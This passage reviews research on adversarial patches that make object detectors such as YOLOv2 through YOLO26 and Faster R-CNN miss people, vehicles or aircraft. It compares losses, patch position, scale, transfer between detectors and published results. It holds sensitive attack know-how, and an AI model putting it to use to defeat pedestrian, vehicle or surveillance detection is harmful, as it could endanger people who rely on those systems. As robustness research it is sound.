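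A threshold of 0.9 is especially hard for YOLOv3 to meet because its confidence is the product of two scores. An objectness of 0.94 and a "person" score of 0.94 give 0.88, so the person would count as hidden. A Faster R-CNN detection with a "person" probability of 0.94 would meet the threshold. The researchers expected any clearly visible person to score above 0.9. Reporting how often each detector met that threshold without a patch, and repeating the count at each detector's usual threshold, would show how much of the gap between the detectors comes from the patch.

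## Later YOLO versions without an objectness score or NMS

YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN all date from 2018 or earlier. The company Ultralytics has since released YOLOv5 (2020), YOLOv8 (2023), YOLO11 (2024) and YOLO26 (January 2026), and a separate team published YOLOv10 in 2024. Most of these later versions have no objectness score, and two can work without NMS, which changes what an attacker has to lower.

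| Version | Preset box shapes | Separate branches for class and position | Objectness score | NMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (original) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| YOLOv8 | no | yes | no | yes |
| YOLOv10 | no | yes | no | no |
| YOLO11 | no | yes | no | yes |
| YOLO26 | no | yes | no | optional |

The original YOLOv5 still starts from template boxes and multiplies objectness by a class score, so the losses developed for YOLOv2 also apply to it. However, the YOLOv5 page in Ultralytics's documentation covers YOLOv5u, a variant with a newer head (the last part of the network, which produces the boxes and scores). The name "YOLOv5" alone in a paper could therefore refer to either design.

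Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, credit YOLOv8 with dropping the template boxes and splitting the head into two branches. Each grid position now produces one candidate box, and the network predicts the distances from that point to the box's four sides. A 640 by 640 pixel image has grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 positions, or 8,400 candidates. The threshold applies only to confidence, so an attacker who wants the object to vanish can ignore how the detector predicts the box, unless the attack's loss also tries to move the box.

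When the class and position branches are separate, a loss on the "person" score sends its gradient through the class branch and the shared layers, but not through the position branch. The detector may therefore place the box accurately until the confidence drops below the threshold. This doesn't hinder the attack, because the detector then discards the box.

Removing objectness has a more direct effect. For YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26, Ultralytics gives the raw output as four position numbers plus one score per class for each candidate. With 80 classes that makes 84 numbers per box, compared with 85 in YOLOv2. YOLOv10 has no objectness score either, according to *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. To hide a person, the attacker must now achieve

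max over i of person score(i) < threshold

where i runs over every candidate that could pass for a detection of that person. In YOLOv8 and YOLO11, every overlapping box still has to fail, because NMS will keep any good one that survives. But the attacker can no longer lower one score to reduce the confidence of every class at once. To remove the box whatever its label, the attacker has to minimise the highest class score instead.

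### The same person scored by two heads

Suppose two detectors both report a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.81 and discard boxes below 0.25. The first multiplies an objectness score of 0.9 by a "person" score of 0.9. The second has only a "person" score, which is 0.81. Both use the sigmoid function to turn raw scores into probabilities, so the drop in raw score needed to bring the confidence below 0.25 indicates how much the patch has to change the detector's output.

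| What the patch lowers | Starting score | Score at the threshold | Drop in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, objectness only | 0.90 | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| First detector, both scores equally | 0.90 each | 0.50 each | 2.2 each |
| Second detector, "person" score | 0.81 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Neither a detector with separate objectness and class scores nor one with a single score is clearly easier to attack. A pattern that removes the visual evidence for a person may lower both objectness and the class score, and then each needs a smaller drop than the single score would. A pattern that affects only objectness has to lower it further than if the class score fell too.

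Removing objectness also makes the class score a better target for an attack. In YOLOv2, lowering the "person" score alone usually only changed the label, because objectness stayed high and the probability taken from "person" went to other classes. In YOLOv8 and later versions, each class has its own sigmoid, so lowering one score doesn't raise the others. If "person" falls from 0.81 to 0.10 and "teddy bear" stays at 0.02, the detector reports nothing. The attack produces a wrong label only if the pattern happens to raise another class above the threshold.

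### Training for one box per object

YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained not to produce duplicate boxes. Both have two heads that share the same image features. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two heads differ in training. For each real object, the one-to-many head treats ten candidates as correct, so it tends to produce a cluster of confident boxes, and NMS must remove the extras. The one-to-one head shortlists seven candidates and treats only the best one as correct. It returns at most 300 boxes per image, which don't go through NMS. Unlike with the proposals in Faster R-CNN, the detector removes any box that scores below a confidence threshold, whatever its rank.

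The condition for vanishing is the same for both heads, but the attacker has far fewer boxes to suppress with the one-to-one head. Suppose the one-to-many head scores three boxes on a pedestrian at 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66, while the one-to-one head scores them at 0.81, 0.08 and 0.05. If a patch lowers only the first box's score to 0.10, the detector still reports the pedestrian with the one-to-many head, because NMS keeps the second box, but misses the pedestrian with the one-to-one head.

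The argument that hundreds of boxes must fail together is therefore much weaker for these versions. It may still partly hold, because the other candidates' low scores come from a clean image. A patch changes features that all the candidates share, and a candidate that narrowly lost in training could score higher when the usual winner's score drops. An attacker still has reason to include every candidate in the loss.

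Which head runs depends on the software settings. Jocher and colleagues call the one-to-one head YOLO26's default, but according to Ultralytics' *New Release* notes, version 8.4.142 of its software uses the one-to-many head with NMS by default. The one-to-many head scores 0.6 to 0.8 mAP points higher on COCO. An attacker who doesn't know the operator's setting has to fool both heads. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* did this for YOLOv10 by lowering the raw "person" scores from both, although it still calls its loss an "objectness" loss.

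White-box attacks on YOLOv10 can also fail because code in the model's head blocks the gradient. Quaranta (2025) found this code in *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino. Anyone with the source code can delete it, but if it is left in, a failed attack could make the detector look robust when it is not.

### Old patches on new detectors

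Newer versions do not seem consistently harder to attack when the attacker trains a patch against them. Old patches often work poorly on them, but the most direct test does not separate the effect of the detector's age from other factors.

Quaranta fine-tuned YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 to detect drones and tested ten published patches on 100 images. Five came from work on hiding aircraft from overhead cameras, four from Thys and colleagues' work on people, and one from Brown and colleagues' work on classifiers. Quaranta copied the patches from the papers, enlarged them and placed them at the centre of each drone, scaled to half the length of the bounding box's shorter side.

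The most effective patch lowered mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by 7.5 points on YOLOv5, 9.5 on YOLOv8 and 2.8 on YOLOv10. A plain white patch lowered it by 10.3, 7.1 and 2.7 points. The thesis does not make clear whether the two patches were the same size. If they were, the old pattern did little more than cover part of the drone, and YOLOv10's small loss reflects its tolerance of occlusion more than any resistance to adversarial patterns.

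Quaranta suggests that more recent YOLO versions are more resilient, but the ranking changed with the training data. When the detectors were also trained on synthetic drone pictures, the same patch lowered YOLOv5's score by 23.0 points, YOLOv8's by 2.3 and YOLOv10's by 9.8. None of the ten patches was made to hide drones, so their weakness is little evidence of whether old patches for people still hide people.

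### New patches on new detectors

Quaranta then trained patches on each detector, using a loss that lowered its confidence in the drone boxes it reported. The table gives the drop in recall in percentage points, from a starting recall of 96% for YOLOv5 and 91% for the other two. "Tiles" are small patterns repeated three by three across the drone's whole visible surface. The control columns give the larger of the drops caused by plain white and random noise, and the last column gives the range over three colour schemes.

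| Detector | Control patch | Patch trained on another version | Patch trained on this version | Control tiles | Tiles trained on this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 5–6 | 57 | 34 | 62–63 |
| YOLOv8 | 7 | 1–5 | 59 | 25 | 51–54 |
| YOLOv10 | 3 | 2–7 | 26 | 17 | 40–53 |

Patches trained on a single YOLO version worked well only on that version. On the others, they usually did no better than white or noise patches. The patch trained on YOLOv8 cut that model's recall by 59 points, but an attacker who tried only the YOLOv5 patch on it might wrongly conclude that YOLOv8 is robust.

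YOLOv10 was the hardest to fool with a single patch in all three colour schemes. The gap narrowed with tiles, and YOLOv10's largest drop was about the same as YOLOv8's. The control tiles also did less damage to YOLOv10, so the trained pattern accounts for 23 to 36 points of its loss, compared with 26 to 29 for YOLOv8.

YOLOv10 was not the easiest of the three detectors to attack, which suggests that having one confident box per object does not make a detector much easier to attack, though the detectors also differ in other ways. The comparison may not test the loss of objectness, because Quaranta ran all three models through the Ultralytics software without specifying the YOLOv5 design. If it was YOLOv5u, it also had the newer head, which has no objectness score.

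Raising the confidence threshold makes the tiles look far more effective. Quaranta counted a drone as hidden if the detector missed it or gave it a confidence below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, the best tiles for YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 hid 66%, 53% and 53% of drones from the detector used to train them. At 0.90, all three rates were 100%. The thesis gives no rates for drones without tiles, and many of those drones might also have scored below 0.90.

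*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, has the broadest comparison across YOLO versions for person detection. It trained its attack, TriPatch, separately on each detector. The table gives mAP on the Inria photographs, with each detector's own output on clean images counted as 100.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 |
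|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 13.9 | 19.7 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| T-SEA | 14.2 | 23.1 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| TriPatch | 12.0 | 18.9 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Newer YOLO versions are not steadily more robust. YOLOv4 was the most robust to all three attacks, and TriPatch was more effective against YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 than against YOLOv3. The paper does not say whether the two older attacks were retrained for each detector, but the 2019 attack still lowered YOLOv8's score to 16.2. The paper has no plain patch as a control and does not give the patch's size relative to the person in these tests, so it is unclear how much occlusion contributed to the low scores.

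Zhu and colleagues, also in April 2026, did include controls, but YOLOv5 was the newest version they tested. Its mAP over all COCO classes was 58.9 with a grey patch, 60.1 with a noise patch and 53.8 with a white one. A patch trained on YOLOv5 with AdvPatch, a common name for the attack by Thys and colleagues, lowered it to 25.2, and Zhu and colleagues' own patch lowered it to 23.6. An old method can therefore work well on a later detector if the attacker retrains the patch.

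The evidence for YOLO11 comes from Liang and colleagues. Their trained patch usually left YOLO11s with no box at all, even where a grey patch had not hidden the person. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, a study of repeated adversarial training, tested YOLOv10 with patches half as wide as the shorter side of a person's box. On COCO, the AP for people, averaged over several minimum IoUs, was 0.59 without patches and 0.52 with grey ones. In the simplest version of the experiment, which included hardened detectors, trained patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most.

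Those drops look small partly because each person had only a 50% chance of getting a patch. If every patched person had vanished, AP would have fallen to roughly half of 0.59, or 0.30, which is 0.22 below the grey result. A drop of 0.16 is about three-quarters of the largest possible drop. The same patches were also tested on 21 other models from YOLOv9 to YOLO12, but the paper reports only averages over all of them, so the results don't show whether one version resisted better than another.

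None of these studies tested YOLO26, so the effect of its two heads on a patch attack is only predicted from the design. YOLO27, which Ultralytics has announced but not released, may soon change what a patch has to attack again. Sapkota and Karkee describe its larger models as using a transformer to predict a set of boxes directly, much like DETR, the detector that held up best in the *DisPatch* tests.

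## Position and size of a patch on the object

A patch trained for the middle of the body may fail if it sits too high or to one side. Thys and colleagues always pasted their patch at the centre of each person's box during training. In the test photographs where YOLOv2 still found the person, they noticed that the patch was off-centre. Position also seemed to matter when they filmed the printed patch. They judged this by eye and did not measure how fast the effect fades as the patch moves.

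### Why the centre matters

YOLOv2's grid may explain why the patch's position matters. For a person 400 pixels tall, the best-fitting boxes are centred within a cell or two of the middle of the body. The network computes each cell's scores from a wide area of the image, but nearby pixels usually count most. A patch 94 pixels wide at the centre covers about three cells by three, so it supplies most of the input that matters for those boxes' scores. If the patch moves up by 100 pixels, the pixels nearest the middle cells are mostly clothing. The patch can still affect those cells' scores, but training never adjusted its pixels for that position.

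An attacker can make a patch work at more positions by varying its position during training. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* trained a patch of 100 by 100 pixels against YOLOv3, placing it at random with its edge at most 25 pixels from the person. On one photograph, the person's confidence fell to zero at the vast majority of positions in that zone. Average confidence was 0.801 higher with the patch along the edges of an image than in the interior. Corner patches by Saha and colleagues suppressed objects they did not touch, so the paper is too strict in suggesting that a patch can affect a person only if it overlaps a grid cell containing part of that person.

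A patch's effect fades as the distance between it and the object in the image grows. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) tested the kind of patch that Lee and Kolter trained at random positions over the whole image. The patch stopped suppressing detection of a tennis racket when the gap between them reached about 400 pixels. The range depended on the size of the patch, the resolution of the scene and the object itself.

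*TAPDreamer* (2026) reports an extreme case of dependence on position, though it attacked a model that controls a robot, not a detector. Patches trained separately for four positions in the image each cut the robot's success rate to 0%. When the researchers moved the upper-left patch unchanged to the other three corners, the robot succeeded in 93.5% to 95.0% of trials, about as often as with a random patch. Thys and colleagues trained their patch wherever people appeared in the image, so only its position on the person has to stay the same.

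### Searching for the best position

An attacker who edits a single digital image can search for the best patch position instead of fixing it in advance. Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020) did this in *Object Hider* for an Alibaba competition to make YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN and two undisclosed detectors miss objects. They tried two ways of choosing which small squares of each image to change.

Their heatmap method estimates which parts of the image support the boxes that the detector already reports. For a box with confidence y, it computes the following at each position in an intermediate layer of the network:

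h = max(0, sum over k of (∂y/∂A_k) × A_k)

Here A_k is the activation of channel k, or how strongly that channel responds at that position. If two channels have activations of 2 and 1, and the slopes of y are 0.3 and −0.1, then h is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Zhao, Yan and Wei standardised the map for each box and multiplied it by the square root of the box's area, so that small boxes would not dominate. They summed the maps over all boxes and several layers, smoothed the result, and put patches where the total was highest.

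This map comes from the unaltered image, but the sensitive places can shift as the attack changes the picture. The voting method therefore finds positions by means of a trial attack:

1. Attack each detector separately. Allow changes to any pixel, but penalise the sum of their squares, which limits the overall change.
2. For each detector, keep the n squares with the largest changes.
3. Put the detectors' results on a common scale, add them up, and keep the n squares with the highest totals.
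4. Optimise the pixels in those squares to lower the target detectors' confidence scores.

The trial changes for Faster R-CNN were scattered across the image. To concentrate them on the main objects, Zhao, Yan and Wei gave a weight of 0.9 to boxes the detector had reported on the clean image and 0.1 to the others. They also added a third detector, EfficientDet, to the vote.

The reported gains are competition scores, which reward small patches as well as missing boxes. For each image and detector, the score was

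(2 − R/5000) × (1 − N_adv/N_clean)

where R is the number of pixels in the patches and N is the number of boxes before or after the attack. An increase in boxes scored zero. An attack that reduces four boxes to one earns 1.125 with 2,500 pixels and 1.35 with 1,000. The table gives the totals.

| Patches | Heatmap | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Solid squares | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Grids that change only some pixels in each square | 1,936 | 2,400 |
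| Grids of several sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

Voting scored 8% higher than the heatmap when the patches were solid squares and 24% higher when they were simple grids. Switching from solid squares to grids of several sizes roughly doubled both methods' scores, so the shape and size of the patches mattered more than the choice of method. Zhao, Yan and Wei did not test patches at the centre of each object, the simplest position, so it is unclear how much either method improved on it.

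Like PatchBandit by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, *Object Hider* has to search again for every image. But someone carrying a printed patch has to choose one size and one place on the body and rely on them as the view changes.

### How a patch shrinks with distance

A printed patch has a fixed physical size, so it covers fewer pixels as the person moves away. If a person 1.7 m tall holds a 40 cm patch squarely to the camera, then

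patch width in pixels = person's height in pixels × 0.40/1.70

The table assumes that the person is 400 pixels tall at a distance of 3 m. The last column gives the width of a 2 cm stripe printed on the patch.

| Distance | Person's height (pixels) | Patch width (pixels) | Pixels in the patch | Stripe width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 400 | 94 | about 8,900 | 4.7 |
| 12 m | 100 | 24 | about 550 | 1.2 |
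| 30 m | 40 | 9 | about 90 | 0.5 |

The patch hides the same share of the body at every distance, but it appears in less detail from farther away. At 30 m each pixel averages about two stripes, so alternating black and white stripes merge into grey.

Attackers usually resize the patch during training in proportion to the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the patch's width to l = c × d, where d is the diagonal of the person's bounding box and c is a constant. For a box of 150 by 400 pixels, d is 427, and c = 0.22 gives a patch 94 pixels wide. Resizing prepares the patch to work at long range only if the training photographs include people who appear small.

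Small changes in scale can stop a patch from working. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, digitally added a patch to a satellite image and ran Faster R-CNN on it. Shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size eliminated its effect, and so did shrinking the image around it. They had trained all but one of their patches without random transformations, which may partly explain this sensitivity, but they report that adding random resizing to the training did not improve the results.

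Their printed patches were also far from the scale used in training. Each pixel of the satellite images represented 30 cm on the ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to a square 48 m across. Hartnett and colleagues printed it on a sheet 4 feet (1.2 m) wide, about one-fortieth of that width. They suspect scale was the main reason these patches failed when filmed from a drone.

Blurring has a similar effect to distance because it also averages neighbouring pixels. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, the trained patch lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.904 to 0.189 on the 32 training images. A slight blur over 3-by-3-pixel blocks raised it back to 0.817. Training did not penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the patch probably relied on fine detail more than most printed patches do.

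Making the patch larger makes the attack more effective, though not always gradually. With the patches trained in the same study, average confidence fell from 0.711 at a width of 50 pixels to 0.657 at 70 pixels and 0.189 at 100 pixels. *TAPDreamer* found an even sharper change in its robot model. Increasing the patch from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image cut the robot's success rate from 65.6% to 3.9%. With a random patch of the larger size, the success rate was 89.3%.

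Printed patches also lose effect with distance in tests. In *DOEPatch* (2023), patches that worked at 2 to 4 m were weaker at 5 to 7 m, and all of them failed at 8 to 10 m. *MVPatch* (2023) reports a success rate of 71.7% at 1 m for its own patch, with lower rates further away. The distance at which a patch fails depends on its size, the camera and the detector's input resolution, so 8 m is not a general limit.

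At very close range, the camera may capture only part of the patch. A camera with a 60° vertical field of view covers a height of about 58 cm at a distance of 50 cm. If the centre of a 40 cm patch is 15 cm above the middle of the view, the frame cuts off its top 6 cm. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, a 24 cm printed patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. A patch that small should still fit in the frame at 0.5 m, so other effects of close range, such as most of the body being out of view, may also matter.

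### Patterns that work at several sizes

One remedy is to remove the fine detail that distance would destroy. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues grouped the patch's pixels into regions of uniform colour, called superpixels, and adjusted their shapes and colours during training. Against YOLOv2 on the Inria photographs, their best patch lowered AP to 16.3, compared with 25.0 for the patch by Thys and colleagues and 92.2 for random noise. Grouping the pixels only after training gave an AP of 30.6, so it matters that the detector's feedback during training is based on the grouped pattern.

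They also tested the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs, which let them change the pattern without moving anything else. The superpixel patches worked better than the 2019 patch at most distances from 2 to 9 m. All the trained patches tended to lose their effect as the camera moved away, though the results fluctuated from one distance to the next. YOLOv2's confidence also fell with distance for cut-outs without a trained patch, so a low score at 9 m is not entirely due to the pattern.

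Aircraft in overhead images vary greatly in size, both because aircraft differ and because cameras fly at different heights. Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, resized one universal patch to fit each aircraft:

width scale = √((w/4)^α) / patch width

where w is the width of the aircraft's box and α is a scaling factor. They scaled the height in the same way. With α = 2, a 30 by 30 pixel patch becomes 20 by 15 pixels on an aircraft of 80 by 60, a quarter of its width and height.

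On overhead images in the DOTA dataset, this patch lowered YOLOv3's AP for aircraft from 93.1 to 44.9. A patch trained with Thys and colleagues' objectness loss lowered it to 65.4. Lu and colleagues resized both patches, so the difference comes from the rest of the method and does not show how much resizing helped.

Lu and colleagues also varied the patch's initial resolution. AP was 62.3 with a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, 44.9 with 30 by 30, and 49.0 with 50 by 50. They scaled every patch to the aircraft, so patches with more pixels had more detail but did not cover more of the aircraft. They think the extra pixels added noise. Much of the extra detail would also disappear when the patch shrank to fit a small aircraft.

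*The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (2026) trains a single patch to work over a continuous range of sizes, using scaling based on the object's geometry and a loss designed for the task. On MAR20, a set of aircraft images with objects at many scales, it reports a high success rate against YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5, and better results than the attacks it was compared with. All three detectors start from template boxes, so the result may not extend to later YOLO versions that don't use them.

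Resizing the patch along with the aircraft is realistic when the camera climbs, since the aircraft and a printed patch then shrink together in the image. It is less realistic for aircraft of different sizes, because the attacker can reuse the same pattern but has to print a much bigger copy for a large transport plane than for a fighter.

A self-similar patch instead repeats its pattern at several scales within one print. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks*, designed one to withstand both blurring at a distance and partial capture at close range. Suppose a 40 cm patch contains a 10 cm copy of itself. The detector receives the same pattern at the same size, 24 pixels wide, from the whole patch when the person is 100 pixels tall and from the small copy when the person is 400 pixels tall. The copy can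 also stay fully visible when the frame cuts off the edge of the larger pattern.

Li, Wang and colleagues also simulated blur during training. They report high success rates in digital images and found that the patch kept working in simulated and physical scenes as lighting, motion and viewing angle changed. Repetition probably has a drawback, because the small copies take up space and the attacker cannot choose their pixels independently of the larger pattern.

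Zhao, Zhu and colleagues had used a related idea in 2019, nesting a short-range pattern and a long-range one in a single print. They used it to make detectors report false objects, but not in their vanishing attack.

### Range and vehicle type in the TNO study

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well an attack carries over to new ranges and vehicles. They attacked a YOLOv3 model trained to find military and civilian vehicles. Their "patch" was a faint pattern laid over the whole video frame, so it did not shrink as a vehicle moved away. It changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. An attacker would need access to the image after the camera had recorded it.

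The researchers trained the pattern on daytime thermal video of vehicles 1,500 m away and tested it at seven other distances, four of which are in the table.

| Range | mAP without the pattern | mAP with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 89.9% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 77.8% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 98.6% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The mean reduction over all seven ranges was 88.6%. The paper's abstract gives a median above 95%, but the median of the seven published figures is 89.9%. The complete loss at 4,500 m is weak evidence of the pattern's effect, because the detector found few vehicles there even without it. A randomly shuffled version of the pattern reduced mAP by only 16%, so most of the original's effect came from the arrangement of its values.

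The attack also worked on new types of vehicle. Van Lier and colleagues trained it on an infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, then tested it on seven others, including a tank and a pickup truck. The mean reduction was 97.4% in daytime thermal video, 86.9% in night-time thermal video and 75.2% in visible light, with a separate detector and pattern for each type of video. Every vehicle drove in a circle, so the videos covered all orientations, but the results do not separate them.

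Changing the sensor weakened the attack much more than changing the range or vehicle. The daytime thermal pattern reduced mAP by 39% on night-time thermal video and by 29% in visible light. The pattern trained in visible light reduced mAP by only 7% on daytime thermal video and 2% at night. Each sensor had its own YOLOv3 model, so these drops reflect different detector weights as well as different images.

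## One patch that suppresses every detection in the scene

An attacker can't easily attach a patch to every pedestrian, car and sign in a street, but can place an off-object patch elsewhere in the scene. In the most ambitious version, this one patch is meant to make the detector miss everything in view. Lee and Kolter give the example of a sign on the pavement that hides pedestrians, other cars and street signs from a self-driving car.

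### DPatch

Liu and colleagues attempted this in 2018 with DPatch. Training a detector normally requires a list of the real objects in each photograph, with a box and a class for each. Liu and colleagues replaced that list with a single entry for the patch itself:

[patch x, patch y, patch width, patch height, target class]

They then trained the patch to minimise the detector's ordinary training loss. The loss is lowest when the detector outputs only one box, on the patch, with the chosen class. A box on a real object now counts as a false alarm, so reducing the loss should also remove those boxes.

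The targeted version of DPatch uses a real class, such as "tv", while the untargeted version uses class 0. The table gives mAP on the Pascal VOC 2007 test photographs, with the patch in the top left corner.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Targeted, trained on the same detector | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Untargeted, trained on the same detector | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |

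Two of these figures don't match the class results published beside them. The 20 class APs for the untargeted patch on YOLO average 3.4, not 0.00, and those for the targeted patch on Faster R-CNN average 1.4, not 0.98. Either way, the detectors had almost no accuracy left. The patch trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's accuracy more than the targeted patch trained on YOLO did.

False boxes on the patch can't explain most of this drop. AP is computed class by class, so a "tv" box on the patch can lower AP only for "tv", one of 20 classes. Wrong labels on real objects may explain more of it. In one photograph, YOLO missed a bicycle but reported a sofa and a person.

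The patch's effectiveness depended heavily on its target class. After 200,000 training iterations each, a "cow" patch reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.38, while a "boat" patch left it at 33.50. Patch size had little effect, with a 20-by-20-pixel "cow" patch nearly as damaging as an 80-by-80 one, which left mAP at 0.29. Patches trained on COCO photographs were weaker against detectors trained on Pascal VOC, leaving mAP at 28.00 on Faster R-CNN and 24.34 on YOLO.

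### The effect of clipping

These results are much less impressive than they look, because Liu and colleagues never clipped the patch's pixels to the range an image can hold. A 20-by-20-pixel patch covers about 0.2% of a 500-by-375 photograph, but unlimited pixel values can make up for its small size. The network's first layer multiplies each pixel by a set of weights, so a pixel value of 50 contributes 50 times as much as a white pixel. Signals that large could swamp the features of almost any network, which may also be why the patches transferred so well between detectors.

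Lee and Kolter kept the detector's training loss but used the true boxes and labels, and trained the patch to make that loss as large as possible:

maximise over P: E over I, t of [ J( f( A(P, I, t) ), y ) ]

Here J is YOLOv3's training loss and y is the list of real objects in image I. DPatch's loss specifies an output the attacker wants, whereas this one favours any output that is badly wrong about the real objects.

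Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch's loss is weak because its only "true" object is the patch, which falls in a single grid cell. The candidate box responsible for that cell then dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is low even if the detector still finds everything else. They often saw the detector draw a confident box on the patch and still detect the other objects. In their own loss, every grid cell that overlaps a real object's box contributes.

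How well this explanation works depends on how the software weights false alarms. Suppose the detector finds the patch and also gives three real objects an objectness of 0.9. Under DPatch's labels, each of the three is a false alarm with a log loss of −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.3. If the software sums these losses, they contribute 6.9, which is large enough to justify more training. If it averages over all 10,647 candidate boxes that YOLOv3 produces for a 416 by 416 image, they contribute only 0.0006.

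Lee and Kolter trained patches with both losses, with and without clipping, and measured YOLOv3's mAP on COCO at three confidence thresholds.

| Patch | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.2 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

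Among patches that are valid images, theirs was much stronger, removing 82% of the detector's mAP at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 34% for clipped DPatch. Clipping only partly explains why both patches did less damage in the last two rows. The clipped patches also varied in position, size, angle and brightness, while the unclipped ones stayed in the top left corner at 120 by 120 pixels.

The clipped patches could also land on objects, so the last two rows include some occlusion. Lee and Kolter describe clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image but give no figures for a random patch. If they are right, most of the 15.8 points that clipped DPatch removed at the lowest threshold came from covering or disturbing the picture. Those effects would then account for a similar number of the 41.6 points that their own patch removed, and the trained pattern would account for the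 rest, roughly 26 points or more.

### Attracting boxes and suppressing objects

Lee and Kolter plotted the confidence of YOLOv3's candidate boxes before NMS and found that their patch attracted most of them. Liu and colleagues had seen the same effect with DPatch. YOLO's boxes were spread across the image until the patch was placed in the corner, when they gathered in the two grid cells where it lay. Liu and colleagues concluded that the attack works because the patch takes up all the regions the detector considers.

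False boxes on the patch can't be the whole mechanism. In YOLO, a hundred confident boxes on a patch in the corner don't remove a car's box on the other side of the image, because NMS deletes only overlapping boxes. Faster R-CNN keeps only 300 proposals, but its first round of NMS thins out boxes that cover the same spot, so a small patch is unlikely to fill all 300 places. For the car to vanish, its own scores have to fall, so the patch must change the features that the network computes at the car's position. It can do this because each feature depends on a wide area of the image.

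Training a patch to maximise the detector's training loss can make progress by creating false boxes instead of hiding objects. With a log loss, lowering a real object's objectness from 0.9 to 0.1 raises that box's loss from 0.11 to 2.30, and raising an empty box's objectness from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the loss by the same amount.

False boxes on the patch may explain some of the drop in mAP. Lee and Kolter's clipped patch developed zebra stripes, and at the lowest threshold "zebra" had the lowest AP of all 80 classes, at 1.27. Confident "zebra" boxes on the patch, ranked above the real zebras, would produce that result. But no class had an AP above 34.7, and one striped patch is unlikely to produce false boxes that lower AP in every class. The detector probably missed some objects too, but mAP doesn't show how many.

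Pavlitskaya and colleagues provide a better test of suppression. Their objectness loss does not reward the patch for attracting boxes. They also compare the number of boxes detected with the trained patch to the number detected with a white patch, so a false box on the trained patch makes the attack score worse.

### Moving and resizing the patch

Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared three ways of placing the patch during training. They trained patches of 100 by 100 pixels against YOLOv3, placing them always at the centre of the image, inside a window that starts at the centre and grows, or at random positions over the whole image. For the second and third methods, they also tried giving each image in a batch (the group of images used for one update) its own position.

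| Position during training | Same position across a batch | Different position for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the centre | 18.2% | not tested |
| Growing window | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Random | 72.1% | 73.5% |

The fixed patch had a success rate of 95% when it stayed where it was trained, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that moving it by as little as one pixel cut this to about 18%. YOLOv3's structure may explain this sensitivity. The network halves the image's width and height in each of five steps. If the patch moves by one pixel, its pixels line up with different filter weights at these steps, so the same pattern produces different features. Only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels keeps the alignment at every step.

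Random placement made the patch about 20 percentage points less effective at its best position but usable elsewhere. Varying the position within a batch added only 0.9 to 1.4 points, less than the 3.75-point variation between runs. The growing window took as long to train as random placement (36 hours) and produced a weaker patch.

The result also qualifies Liu and colleagues' claim that DPatch works equally well anywhere. They compared a "bike" patch trained in one corner with another trained at random positions, and Faster R-CNN's mAP was about 25 with both. That comparison doesn't test whether a patch trained in one corner works elsewhere.

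Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested patches from 20 by 20 to 140 by 140 pixels, though on only eight images. Patches smaller than 60 by 60 never reached a success rate of 50%. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the image, the rate exceeded 90%, and larger patches added little. DPatch, by contrast, almost disabled Faster R-CNN with a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. The most likely reason is that DPatch did not clip its pixel values, though the detectors and measures also differ.

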